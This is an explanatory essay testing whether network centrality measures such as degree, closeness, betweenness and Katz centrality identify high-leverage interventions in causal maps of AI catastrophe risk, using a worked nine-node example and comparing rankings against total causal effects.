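# Can network centrality find high-leverage interventions in causal maps of AI risk?

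## What is a causal map of AI risk, and what makes an intervention high leverage?

A causal map is a diagram of what someone believes causes what. Its boxes, called nodes, represent factors such as safety testing or competition between companies, and each arrow represents a claim that one factor influences another. Analysts draw causal maps of AI risk because a catastrophe involving advanced AI would probably have several interacting causes, and a list of dangers leaves out the interactions. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, use "catastrophic" loosely to mean harm on the order of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global political order.

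Some analysts use network centrality to decide where to intervene in a map with dozens of nodes. Centrality measures score each node by its position in the network, for instance by how many paths run through it. The scores are easy to compute because they require little more than the map itself. But a high score may not mean that intervening at that node would reduce the risk by much. Testing whether it does requires a measure of risk reduction that does not depend on centrality.

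### The parts of a map

An arrow runs from cause to effect and usually has a sign. A plus sign means the two factors move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. Some maps also give each arrow a number, called the edge weight, for the strength of the influence.

A path is a chain of arrows joined head to tail. It is positive if it contains an even number of minus signs and negative if it contains an odd number. For example, if competitive pressure reduces safety testing, and safety testing reduces undetected flaws, then competitive pressure increases undetected flaws.

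A path that returns to its starting node forms a feedback loop. Suppose accidents raise public concern, concern brings regulation, and regulation reduces accidents. That loop has one minus sign, so it dampens any initial change, and modellers call it a balancing loop. A spending race between two developers, each reacting to the other, has no minus signs, so it amplifies any initial change and is usually called a reinforcing loop. A map without loops is acyclic.

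### Three kinds of map

Much of what an analyst can compute from a causal map depends on the kind of map. Three of the methods in *Seven methods for mapping systems* (Barbrook-Johnson and Penn, 2023) matter most here.

A Bayesian network is an acyclic map in which every node has a set of possible states and a table of probabilities for those states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. No single number represents the weight of an arrow. The tables grow quickly with the number of causes: an on/off node with two on/off causes needs four probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn note that modellers therefore tend to allow each node no more than two incoming arrows.

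In return, the modeller gets actual probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, see two advantages for AI risk. The network makes conditional structure explicit, as in a cyberattack whose later stages can succeed only if the earlier ones did, and the modeller can update the estimates as test results or incidents come in. They also report that such networks scale badly and that it is hard to get well-calibrated numbers from experts.

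A causal loop diagram shows feedback, using arrows that have signs but normally no weights. People mostly read it by eye or use it as a first draft of a simulation. Anyone who computes centrality on one has to treat all the arrows as equally strong or invent strengths for them.

Fuzzy cognitive maps have signs, weights and, usually, loops. Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026), in *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, give the current definition. Each weight e_ij, on the arrow from node i to node j, lies between −1 and +1. Each node has an activity level between 0 and 1, and the map runs in steps:

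C_j(t+1) = Φ( Σ_i C_i(t) · e_ij )

Each node that points to node j contributes its current level multiplied by the weight of its arrow to j. The function Φ squashes the sum of these contributions into the range from 0 to 1, which gives the next level of node j.

*Beyond DAGs* (Osoba and Kosko, 2019) works through a small example about dolphins and a shark. Each of the five nodes is on or off, and a node switches on when its weighted input is above zero. The modeller starts by switching on the shark threat. At the next step the pod clusters and flees, then the dolphins tire, then they rest. Resting attracts a shark, so the sequence starts again. This repeating cycle of four states is the map's prediction. If the modeller instead holds the threat on throughout, to represent a shark that keeps chasing, the map settles into a cycle of three states.

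So the output is a pattern, and Osoba and Kosko acknowledge that the method gives up numerical precision so that it can model feedback and remain easy to compute. The pattern can also be sensitive to the weights. Adigun and colleagues made seven altered copies of a 13-node map of stroke risk, randomly deleting some arrows, flipping the signs of others and adding noise to the weights. One copy always settled into the same fixed state, while another settled into either of two fixed states or a five-step cycle, depending on where it started.

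### How experts build them

In the usual group exercise, as Koessler and Schuett describe it, participants brainstorm events related to an issue, cluster them and draw arrows between them. They then look for central events, clusters and feedback loops in the finished map, which at this stage is qualitative and contains no likelihoods. A whiteboard and sticky notes are enough, but software lets people take part remotely and anonymously, which could help when the experts work for rival companies. Koessler and Schuett's review cites published AI examples, including a map of milestones towards transformative AI and one of feedback in regulation.

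A map can also come from texts. Osoba and Kosko turned Graham Allison's book on the danger of war between the United States and China into a fuzzy cognitive map and supported its arrows with passages from the book and related sources.

Weights are difficult to set because experts agree far more readily on the sign of an arrow than on its strength, and the same expert may give a different strength on another day. Modellers in this tradition speak of an "articulation burden", and Osoba and Kosko propose asking each expert only for −1, 0 or +1 and averaging the answers. To average maps that have different nodes, the modeller first adds the missing nodes to each map with weights of zero. If one expert draws an arrow at +1 and an equally weighted colleague omits it, the merged map has an arrow of +0.5. Merging fuzzy cognitive maps always produces another fuzzy cognitive map, but merging acyclic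 maps can create a loop if two experts draw arrows in opposite directions between the same two nodes.

### A nine-node example

A small example map with nine nodes and ten arrows makes the rest concrete. Its weights are invented rather than estimated, and were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and to show the differences between measures clearly.

The outcome node is the one whose value the decision maker wants to change, which here is catastrophe (C). Three arrows point to it. Undetected flaws in AI systems (F) and dangerous capability in hostile hands (H) raise the risk, with weights of +0.4 and +0.2. Emergency response (E) lowers it, with a weight of −0.3.

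Further back in the causal chain, safety testing (T) reduces undetected flaws (−0.5), and security (S) reduces hostile actors' access to dangerous capability (−0.4). Competitive pressure (R) reduces both testing (−0.6) and security (−0.5), and government coordination (G) eases that pressure (−0.3). Open publication (O) lets outsiders find flaws in what developers publish (O→F, −0.3), but it also lets hostile actors use what is published (O→H, +0.6).

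The same information can be written as an adjacency matrix, a grid with one row and one column per node. Each entry is the weight of the arrow from the row's node to the column's node, or zero if there is no arrow.

| From \ to | G | R | T | S | O | F | H | E | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
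| T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| O | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.4 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each node's row lists what it influences, and its column lists what influences it. Statisticians often use the transposed layout, with causes in the columns, so comparing formulas requires checking which layout each one uses. All the non-zero entries here lie above the diagonal. An ordering of the nodes that does this exists if and only if the map is acyclic.

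The example is simpler than any of the three kinds above. It has signs and weights but no loops, and it is linear, meaning that each node is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus whatever the map omits. A one-unit rise in undetected flaws adds 0.4 units to the risk, whatever the values of the other nodes. A Bayesian network with the same nodes and arrows, where each node is either on or off, would need 25 probabilities instead of ten weights.

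### Total effect

A decision maker needs to know how much the outcome changes when a node changes. Tanaka, Yagishita and Miyakawa (2011), in *Application of Mathematical Optimization Procedures to Intervention Effects in Structural Equation Models*, define the total effect of one variable on another as the change in the second when the first rises by one unit and all random disturbances are held at zero. In a linear acyclic map, we can compute this effect by multiplying the weights along each path from the node to the outcome, then adding the products. *Graphical Criteria for Efficient Total Effect Estimation via Adjustment* (2019) traces this rule to the geneticist Sewall Wright's work of 1934.

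*A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (Shimokawa, 2025) splits the sum into a direct effect and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the weight on the arrow from cause to outcome, and the indirect effect is everything that passes through other nodes. In the example, F, H and E have only direct effects on C, while the other five nodes have only indirect effects.

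Open publication is the instructive case. It has two paths to catastrophe:

- Through undetected flaws, O→F→C: (−0.3) × (+0.4) = −0.12. More publication means fewer hidden flaws and so less risk.
- Through hostile hands, O→H→C: (+0.6) × (+0.2) = +0.12. More publication means more dangerous capability in circulation and so more risk.

The sum is −0.12 + 0.12 = 0. With these weights, a policy that made developers publish more or less would not change the risk, although it would visibly change two of the three factors that directly affect the catastrophe. The drawing alone shows a node with two strong arrows and short paths to the outcome.

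Competitive pressure also has two paths, but they reinforce each other. Each contains two minus signs, so both are positive. The full list follows, in order of size.

| Node | Calculation | Total effect on C |
|---|---|---|
| F, undetected flaws | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| E, emergency response | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| T, safety testing | (−0.5)(+0.4) | −0.2 |
| H, capability in hostile hands | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| R, competitive pressure | (−0.6)(−0.5)(+0.4) + (−0.5)(−0.4)(+0.2) = 0.12 + 0.04 | +0.16 |
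| S, security | (−0.4)(+0.2) | −0.08 |
| G, government coordination | (−0.3)(+0.16) | −0.048 |
| O, open publication | (−0.3)(+0.4) + (+0.6)(+0.2) = −0.12 + 0.12 | 0 |

A centrality measure would have to reproduce this order, at least roughly, to be a good guide to the causal effects in this map. T and H tie for third place.

For larger maps nobody traces paths by hand. If A is the adjacency matrix, multiplying it by itself gives A², whose entries are the summed products over all two-arrow paths; A³ does the same for three arrows, and so on. Tanaka and colleagues give the resulting formula for the matrix of all total effects:

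A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹A

where I is the identity matrix. In the example the longest path, from G to C, has four arrows, so the sum stops after A⁴. In a map with loops it never stops, because a route can go round a loop any number of times, and it settles on a finite value only if the influence shrinks fast enough on the way.

The path rule has limits outside linear maps. Osoba and Kosko prove a version for fuzzy cognitive maps that multiplies the weights along a path and also multiplies by a factor for how responsive each node is at its current level. A node that is almost fully on or off hardly responds, so an intervention's effect depends on the state of the world when it begins. The rule fails in Bayesian networks because multiplying the probability of B given A by the probability of C given B does not generally give the probability of C given A. The analyst instead has to set the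 node to one state and then another, and compute the probability of catastrophe each time.

### From effect to leverage

Total effect is only part of what makes a good intervention. Undetected flaws rank first in the table, but a developer can only reduce them indirectly, by testing more or letting outsiders look for them, and both of those are separate nodes. Nodes next to the outcome also tend to rank high because all the weights are less than one, so each additional arrow shrinks the product of the weights along a path.

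Leverage corrects for this. It is the reduction in risk that an intervention buys per unit of cost:

leverage = (total effect × achievable shift) ÷ cost

The achievable shift is how far a real policy could move the node in the direction that lowers the risk. Only the size of the product matters. Cost can include staff time and political capital as well as money. The table therefore ranks nodes by leverage only if every node can move equally far at equal cost. That assumption is false in practice, but centrality measures don't account for shifts or costs either, so the comparison is fair.

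The formula also has the advantage of not depending on the node's units, as the total effect alone does. If an analyst measures testing in units half as large, its total effect per unit halves and the achievable shift doubles, so the leverage stays the same.

Tanaka and colleagues make a related complaint that earlier methods for choosing interventions assumed the analyst could intervene freely, regardless of cost. Their own interventions also change the strength of arrows, whereas the definition above covers only changes to nodes. This difference matters for open publication. Suppose developers delayed the release of the most dangerous details, so that outsiders could still find flaws but the arrow from O to H dropped from +0.6 to zero. The total effect of publication would then be −0.12, so publication, which previously had no leverage, would modestly reduce risk.

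The direction of an intervention matters as much as the size of its effect, and a score without a sign doesn't show which direction to push. In *Places to Intervene in a System*, the systems analyst Donella Meadows (1997) repeats a story from her teacher Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics. Forrester would identify a company's leverage point, only to find that "everyone is pushing it in the wrong direction".

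### Influence on the whole map, and bottlenecks

Meadows describes leverage points as places where a small shift produces "big changes in everything". This differs from leverage on a single outcome, and the two can rank nodes very differently. Leverage in Meadows's sense can be measured in the example by adding up the sizes of each node's total effects on all the other nodes, ignoring signs. Competitive pressure scores by far the highest at 1.76, followed by open publication (0.9), government coordination (0.83), testing (0.7), security (0.48), undetected flaws (0.4), emergency response (0.3) and hostile hands (0.2).

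In this second ranking, the three nodes with arrows straight to the catastrophe come last, and open publication rises from the bottom to second place. A decision maker who wants to reshape the whole AI industry might reasonably care about this ranking, but it is misleading for someone trying to prevent the catastrophe. Much of the appeal of centrality may come from confusing these two aims.

A bottleneck is a node that every route between two other nodes passes through. In the example, competitive pressure is a bottleneck because government coordination can affect the catastrophe only through it. But a bottleneck doesn't necessarily have a strong effect on the outcome. The total effect of competitive pressure is less than half that of undetected flaws.

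Bottlenecks matter a great deal where every step is necessary. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) contains Bayesian networks of AI-assisted attacks, including one for ransomware, whose steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The modellers assume that an attack succeeds only if every step does, so completely blocking any step would stop it. But if the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, halving any one of them halves the total. A step's position in the sequence is then no reason to prefer it, and the choice depends on which step is cheapest to make harder.

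There must also be no other route to the harm. A set of diagrams made for Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on existential risk, shows how a dangerous technology might lead to catastrophe when researchers develop hazardous information, it spreads, and someone uses it. The diagrams also show routes that don't require the information to spread. The researchers may use it themselves, or a laboratory accident may cause the harm before anyone has deployed anything. Stopping the spread prevents nothing in those cases, but it would still look like a bottleneck if the person drawing the map hadn't thought of the other routes.

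## How do path-based measures rank the nodes of a causal map?

Path-based measures score a node by the paths that start at, end at or pass through it. In their standard form, they ignore the signs and weights of the arrows. The best known come from the study of social networks. According to *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality*, Freeman's 1979 review reduced the published measures to three basic ideas: degree, closeness and betweenness. All three are highest at the centre of a star, where one person talks to everyone and the others talk only to that person. *Leverage analysis* (Murphy and Jones, 2020) applied these measures to causal loop diagrams and interpreted each one for people planning an intervention.

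### Degree and path counts

A node's degree is its number of arrows. On a causal map it helps to split this into in-degree, the number of arrows coming in, and out-degree, the number going out. If a_ij is 1 when an arrow runs from node i to node j, and 0 otherwise, then

out-degree(i) = Σ_j a_ij

Analysts often call a node with a high degree a hub. Murphy and Jones read a high out-degree as power, because a change in that node affects many others. A node with a high in-degree is influenced by many others, which they think could make it either very volatile or very stable. In the nine-node example, competitive pressure, undetected flaws, hostile hands and the catastrophe tie for the highest degree, with three arrows each. Competitive pressure and open publication have the highest out-degree, with two outgoing arrows each.

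Degree looks only one arrow ahead, whereas counting a node's outgoing paths follows the arrows as far as they go. In an acyclic map we can do this from the bottom up:

paths(i) = Σ_j a_ij · (1 + paths(j))

Each arrow counts as a path, and it also forms a longer path with every path that starts at the node it points to. Undetected flaws have one outgoing path, F→C. Safety testing has two, T→F and T→F→C, and so does security. Competitive pressure has two arrows, each leading to a node with two outgoing paths, so it has six paths in total. Government coordination has seven, because its single arrow leads to competitive pressure and so adds one path to those six. Open publication has four, while hostile hands and emergency response have one each. In a map with loops, the count can grow without limit, so analysts either forbid repeated nodes or give longer paths less weight, as Katz centrality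 does.

People usually take a high count as a sign that a node is an upstream driver. *Mendelian randomization and causal networks for systematic analysis of omics* (2020), which deals with causal networks of biological measurements, suggests that a node with many outgoing arrows and a long chain of effects might be a good target for intervention, and suggests using nodes with many incoming arrows for prediction. The advice on prediction makes sense for AI risk, since a node with many causes reflects what is happening in much of the map. The advice on intervention works only if influence persists along the chain. The formula always gives a cause a higher count than anything it points to, however weak the arrow between them, but total effects tend to shrink as we move upstream.

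### Closeness and the direction of the arrows

Closeness is high for a node that can reach many others in few steps, so analysts read it as a sign of a good spreader. Let n be the number of nodes in the map, r_i the number that node i can reach, and d(i, j) the number of arrows on the shortest path from i to j. A common version is

closeness(i) = [r_i / (n − 1)] × [r_i / Σ_j d(i, j)]

where the sum covers only the nodes that i can reach. The right-hand bracket is the inverse of the average distance. The left-hand bracket is the share of the map within reach, and a lot depends on it. Without it, undetected flaws, hostile hands and emergency response would all get a perfect score of 1, because the only node they can reach is one step away, and government coordination would come last. With it, competitive pressure comes first (0.35), followed by government coordination (0.30) and open publication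 (0.28). Testing and security score 0.17, and the three nodes next to the catastrophe score 0.13.

Murphy and Jones interpret a node with high closeness as one that holds a system together and probably resists change. A strategy could therefore succeed or fail at such a node, so high closeness gives the decision maker little guidance.

All of this assumes that distances run outwards, from causes to effects. If they run inwards, the nodes with the highest closeness are the ones that are easiest to influence. NetworkX, a Python library for network analysis, uses inward distances by default for directed graphs, so a user who wants outward distances has to reverse the graph first. With the default setting, the catastrophe is the most central node in the nine-node example, with a closeness of 0.50. Government coordination, open publication and emergency response all score zero because no arrows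 lead to them.

The R function *centrality_closeness* has a different default. It has separate inward and outward modes, but unless the user chooses one, it uses a mode called "all", which ignores direction. In that mode, undetected flaws and hostile hands tie for first place at 0.53. The same measure on the same map can therefore give three different results for first place, depending on a setting that a published ranking may not mention. NetworkX 2.2 and earlier also had a bug that produced outward distances when the user supplied lengths for the arrows, so an old script may now give the ranking for the opposite direction.

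### Betweenness

Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. Let σ_st be the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σ_st(v) the number of those that pass through v. Then

betweenness(v) = Σ σ_st(v) / σ_st

where the sum covers every ordered pair of other nodes with a path between them. If two shortest paths tie, a node on one of them gets half a point.

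*Betweenness centrality measures for directed graphs* (White and Borgatti, 1994) adapts the measure to networks whose links have a direction. White and Borgatti had communication in mind, where a person who sits on every shortest path between two others can distort or withhold their messages. On a causal map, the equivalent would be a mediator, a factor through which other factors have their effects. Murphy and Jones call it a gate point or bottleneck.

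The scores for the nine-node example are easy to check by hand:

- Competitive pressure lies on every path from government coordination to testing, security, undetected flaws, hostile hands and the catastrophe. That makes 5.
- Testing gets one point for the path from competitive pressure to undetected flaws and another for the path from government coordination to undetected flaws. Both of those causes also have two equally short paths to the catastrophe, one through testing and one through security, so testing gets two half points. It scores 3, and so does security.
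- Undetected flaws get a full point for the path from testing to the catastrophe, and half a point each for the paths from open publication, competitive pressure and government coordination. They score 2.5, as do hostile hands.
- Government coordination, open publication and emergency response score 0 because no arrows enter them, and the catastrophe scores 0 because none leave it.

The zeros are a serious problem for anyone looking for interventions. A node needs both an incoming and an outgoing arrow to lie between two others, but the policies and other levers in a causal map often have no incoming arrows because the decision maker sets them. Betweenness then gives the lowest possible score to the nodes that the decision maker controls most directly.

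### How the scores compare with the total effects

The table sorts the nodes by the size of their total effect on the catastrophe. Its last row gives the rank correlation between each measure and the total effects. The correlation is +1 if the two rankings are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Node | Size of total effect | Degree | Outgoing paths | Outward closeness | Betweenness |
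|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, undetected flaws | 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 2.5 |
| E, emergency response | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| T, safety testing | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 3 |
| H, capability in hostile hands | 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 2.5 |
| R, competitive pressure | 0.16 | 3 | 6 | 0.35 | 5 |
| S, security | 0.08 | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 3 |
| G, government coordination | 0.048 | 1 | 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| O, open publication | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.28 | 0 |
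| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.30 | −0.81 | −0.76 | 0.15 |

Path counting does worst, ranking government coordination first although only open publication has a smaller effect. Betweenness gives a score of zero to emergency response, which has the second-largest effect in the map. The weights are invented, so the exact correlations mean little, but the reasons behind them apply generally. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) points out that an acyclic graph contains the complete causal information only together with its "causal conditionals", which describe how each node depends on its direct causes. Path-based measures use the graph but not the conditionals.

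Outward closeness and path counting do much better against the other standard from the previous section, a node's influence on the whole map. Their rank correlations with that influence are 0.95 and 0.90, so they track overall influence but not leverage on the catastrophe. Betweenness does poorly against both standards, with a correlation of 0.21 for influence on the whole map.

Ranking the nodes by how few arrows separate them from the catastrophe is cruder than any of the four measures but does better, with a rank correlation of 0.74 with the total effects. *Probabilistic Structural Controllability in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2015) calls the tendency to intervene as near the target as possible the "proximity principle" and treats it as common sense. I don't expect this ranking to do so well on every map, and it ignores cost. But it does take the outcome into account, whereas standard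 centrality treats the catastrophe like any other of the nine nodes.

### Does causal influence take the shortest path?

*Centrality and Network Flow* (Borgatti, 2005) offers a deeper explanation for the mismatch. It argues that every centrality measure assumes a particular kind of traffic, and it classifies traffic by its route and by how it moves from node to node. Traffic may follow shortest paths, paths that never repeat a node, trails that never repeat a link, or walks that can repeat both. It may move by transfer, as a parcel does when it leaves one node for the next. It may also move by serial replication, as gossip does when it stays with the teller and passes to one neighbour at a time, or by broadcast, which reaches all the neighbours at once.

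Borgatti then simulated different kinds of traffic and looked at how quickly and how often each kind reached each node. The standard formulas were fully correct only for the kinds of traffic they assume, and gave the "wrong" answer for the rest. Borgatti also noted that the most common measures don't suit most of the kinds of traffic researchers care about.

Betweenness makes three such assumptions, which Bockholt and Zweig (2021), in *A systematic evaluation of assumptions in centrality measures by empirical flow data*, set out in detail. Traffic takes shortest paths, it moves by transfer, and equal amounts flow between every pair of nodes. Causal influence fits none of them:

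- It uses every route. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) gives the general definition of causal influence as the existence of a directed path, with no condition on its length.
- It doesn't divide at a fork as parcels do. A one-unit rise in competitive pressure lowers testing by the full 0.6 and security by the full 0.5.
- The pairs are not equally important. Only one of the five points that competitive pressure earns comes from a path that ends at the catastrophe.

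Causal influence also has a sign, positive or negative, which parcels and gossip lack. Effects along different paths can therefore cancel out, as the two effects of open publication do.

A small change to the example shows how much the assumption about routes affects the scores. Suppose an expert adds an arrow from G to E with a weight of +0.01, because government coordination also improves emergency response very slightly. The new route contributes 0.01 × (−0.3) = −0.003 to the total effect of government coordination, which was −0.048 before. About 94% of the influence still runs through competitive pressure. But the new route has only two arrows and the old ones have four, so betweenness now counts only the route through emergency response when it scores the connection between G and C. The score of emergency response rises from 0 to 1, and that of competitive pressure falls from 5 to 4.

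Counting only the paths that end at the catastrophe fixes some of this. Undetected flaws and hostile hands then come first with 2.5, followed by competitive pressure, testing and security with 1 each. The rank correlation with the total effects rises from 0.15 to 0.55, although emergency response still scores zero. *A measure of betweenness centrality* drops the shortest-path assumption and instead counts how often a random walk between two nodes passes through a third. This includes essentially all paths, with more weight on short ones. But a random walk follows only one arrow at a fork, whereas causal influence travels along both.

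Bockholt and Zweig tested how much such violations matter in practice, using recorded journeys by US air passengers and London public transport users, and recorded moves by players of two online games. In one game, players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. The researchers replaced the assumptions in the formulas one at a time with the recorded routes and compared the rankings.

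Standard betweenness rankings correlated highly overall with rankings based on real routes, while closeness rankings correlated less well. Under both measures, individual nodes changed rank a great deal, including some near the top. Anchorage ranks high in the US airport network because almost every shortest route between Alaska and the contiguous states passes through it, but it drops once the calculation includes how few passengers make that trip. In an example from the Wikipedia game, five players tried to get from "Train" to "Apple", which takes at least three clicks. None of them did it in three, and all of them went through "Food", which isn't on any shortest path.

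This evidence moderately supports betweenness as a measure of transport. It gives little reason to trust betweenness on causal maps, because passengers and players are indivisible and mostly try to be quick, which is close to what betweenness assumes about traffic. Even for passengers and players, the ranking was least reliable as a guide to single nodes, which is what someone choosing an intervention needs.

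### When betweenness finds a real chokepoint

The case for betweenness is strongest when many separate threats have to pass through one node. Suppose five kinds of attacker could cause a catastrophe only by first stealing a trained AI model. The map has an arrow from each attacker to theft, and one from theft to the catastrophe. Theft then has a betweenness of 5, and every other node has 0. If all the weights are positive and below one, theft also has a larger total effect than any single attacker. Preventing theft would stop all five threats, even if the experts had badly misjudged how strong some of them were, which is a strong argument for looking at the map's structure when nobody trusts the weights.

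The argument fails if there is a way round the node, and betweenness can miss one because it ignores longer routes. Suppose one of the attackers is a state that could also set up its own research programme, build a comparable model and use that. This new route has three arrows, one more than the route through theft, so theft would still score 5 even though preventing it would no longer stop the state. A better test is to delete the node from the map and check whether any threat can still reach the outcome. No single node in the nine-node example passes this test, since deleting undetected flaws leaves the routes through hostile hands, and vice versa.

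For high betweenness to indicate leverage, the routes through a node must also carry harm. Competitive pressure has the highest betweenness in the nine-node example because it connects government coordination to everything downstream, and government coordination lowers the risk. A policy that held competitive pressure at its present level would block the only route by which coordination helps. A policy that lowered competitive pressure would reduce the risk, but betweenness doesn't distinguish between the two policies.

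Finally, somebody has to be able to block the node, or nearly so. Otherwise the decision depends on effects and costs again.

### Choosing between measures

Murphy and Jones tried their measures on a causal loop diagram of school reform in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, with 30 nodes and 49 arrows. Their clients wanted schools to teach innovation skills. "Innovation education" had the highest degree, "innovation capacity" the highest betweenness, and "lack of emphasis on innovation skills and competencies" the highest closeness. Murphy and Jones judged the results by whether they made sense to people who knew the problem, and said this gave only weak support to their reading of degree. They couldn't report exactly how the scores were calculated because the algorithms in the mapping software, Kumu, are private. They warn that centrality "is not a measure of change or flow"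 in a social system.

Measures can disagree even on a map with solid science behind it. Holme and Rocha (2021), in *Networks of climate change*, compared two ways of ranking the nodes in a diagram of a large climate model's components. One was PageRank, which Google first used to rank web pages. It scores each node by how often a walker would visit it by following a random outgoing arrow 85% of the time and otherwise jumping to a random node. The other was their own variant of betweenness, which counts the loops that pass through a node instead of the shortest paths, because feedback is central to climate models.

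Both measures put fossil fuel use first, which isn't very informative because most people would put it at the top without any network analysis. They disagreed about fossil fuel reserves, which ranked high on PageRank and low on the loop count, and about "mitigation and adaptation", which ranked low on PageRank and high on the loop count. The disagreement matters more to a decision maker, since mitigation and adaptation represents what people do about the problem. Neither measure would help with the nine-node example. PageRank follows the arrows downstream and ranks the catastrophe highest, and the loop count is zero for every node because the map has no loops.

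Holme and Rocha conclude that researchers should choose a measure they can interpret, preferably after validating several to find which best predicts or explains an observed or simulated outcome. Climate scientists are well placed to do this because their diagram depicts a model they can run. Most causal maps of AI risk have no simulation behind them, and nobody can check the rankings against a record of past catastrophes.

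*Zoo of Centralities* (Shvydun, 2025) catalogues more than 400 centrality measures and related scores, and reports that researchers introduce over forty new ones a year. Some are old measures under new names. Only a limited number have been systematically validated across different types of network, so analysts cannot assume that someone else has checked the measure they choose. Researchers usually test a new measure by comparing it with a few classic ones. With so many measures available, an analyst who already favours an intervention can probably find one that ranks it first. In the nine-node example, an advocate of government coordination could choose path counting, and someone who wants to reduce competition could choose betweenness.

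## How do spectral measures work, and when do their scores equal causal effects?

Spectral measures count every route through a map, however long, whereas betweenness counts only the shortest. They are named after the spectrum of a matrix, the set of its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales certain lists of scores without changing their proportions. The best-known spectral measures are Katz centrality and eigenvector centrality.

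Katz centrality and a node's total effect come from the same infinite sum. We can therefore work out exactly when a spectral score equals a causal effect, and what an analyst would have to change when it doesn't.

### Adding up every route

Let W be the matrix of signed weights for the nine-node example. As the first section explained, each power of W adds up the products of the weights over all routes of one length. In W², for instance, the entry for government coordination and testing is (−0.3) × (−0.6) = +0.18, from the route through competitive pressure. Call the sum over all lengths Z. Multiplying Z by W moves every term along by one place:

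Z = W + W² + W³ + …

ZW = W² + W³ + W⁴ + …

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves Z − ZW = W, or Z(I − W) = W, where I is the identity matrix. Hence

W + W² + W³ + … = W(I − W)⁻¹

The subtraction is valid only if the terms shrink towards zero, which happens exactly when the spectral radius of W, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. An acyclic map always meets this condition. *A Continuous Multi-Component Measure of Directed Acyclicity (DAG-ness)* (2026) gives the standard proof. A route in an acyclic map with n nodes has at most n − 1 arrows, so the nth power of W is zero, and therefore all of W's eigenvalues are zero.

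The condition matters when the map has loops. Suppose an expert adds an arrow from hostile hands to competitive pressure (H→R, +0.5), because developers race harder when hostile actors have dangerous capability. This creates the loop H→R→S→H, whose weights multiply to (+0.5) × (−0.5) × (−0.4) = +0.1. Each lap adds a tenth of the previous change, so the total change is 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + … = 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11 times the original.

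If the product were 1.2 instead, each lap would be larger than the last and the sum would be infinite, but the formula would still give 1/(1 − 1.2) = −5. Software that inverts I − W can output this finite number, with the wrong sign, without warning, so the analyst has to check the spectral radius first. Checking the loops one at a time isn't enough, because two loops of 0.6 that share a node together return 1.2.

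### Why the sum gives total effects

In a linear map, the level of node j is

x_j = Σ_i x_i · w_ij + u_j

where the outside term u_j covers everything the map omits, including policy. Writing all the levels as one row gives x = xW + u, and solving for x gives

x = u(I − W)⁻¹ = u(I + W + W² + …)

A one-unit push on node i therefore changes any other node j by the entry of Z in row i and column j, which is the total effect of i on j. *Targeting Interventions for Volatility Reduction in Network Systems* (Damonte, Cianfanelli and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same equation with the matrix transposed and applies it to changes of opinion, strategic games and Leontief's model of an economy, in which each industry buys from the others.

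Someone trying to prevent the catastrophe needs only the column of Z for C. In the nine-node example, that column gives the same total effects as tracing paths, including the zero for open publication.

When a map has loops, pushing a node and fixing its level have different effects. With the H→R arrow in place, a one-unit push on hostile hands raises that node by 1.11 units and the risk by 0.289 once the feedback settles. If a policy instead fixed the node one unit higher, the loop could not feed back into it, and the risk would rise by 0.26. The calculation also gives only the effects after the map settles, and feedback could take years to go around a loop once.

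### Katz centrality

Leo Katz proposed his measure in 1953 as an index of social status. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for every arrow and a 0 everywhere else, and let α be a discount. The outgoing Katz score of node i is

Katz(i) = Σ_j [αA + α²A² + α³A³ + …]_ij

This is the series above with αA in place of W, so it gives every arrow the same positive weight. The sum over j is the node's total influence on all the nodes. Sharkey (2018), in *Localization of eigenvector centrality in networks with a cut vertex*, explains that Katz thought of α as the fading of influence on each link, which is why shorter routes count for more. The series converges only if α is smaller than 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A.

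In the original acyclic example with a discount of 0.5, undetected flaws, hostile hands and emergency response each score 0.5 because each has a single arrow to the catastrophe. Testing and security score 0.75. Competitive pressure scores highest, at 1.75, followed by open publication (1.5) and government coordination (1.375).

If every arrow had a weight of +0.5, these scores would be causal effects, and the 1.75 for competitive pressure would be the sum of its total effects on all the other nodes. With the actual weights, the scores still have a rank correlation of 0.97 with influence on the whole map, but their rank correlation with total effects on the catastrophe is −0.78.

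The discount α also affects the ranking. When α is close to zero, almost only direct arrows count, so the ranking approaches that of out-degree. When α is 1, the scores are the path counts from the previous section, which put government coordination first with 7 paths. As α rises, government coordination overtakes open publication at about 0.565 and competitive pressure at about 0.794, where 2α³ = 1.

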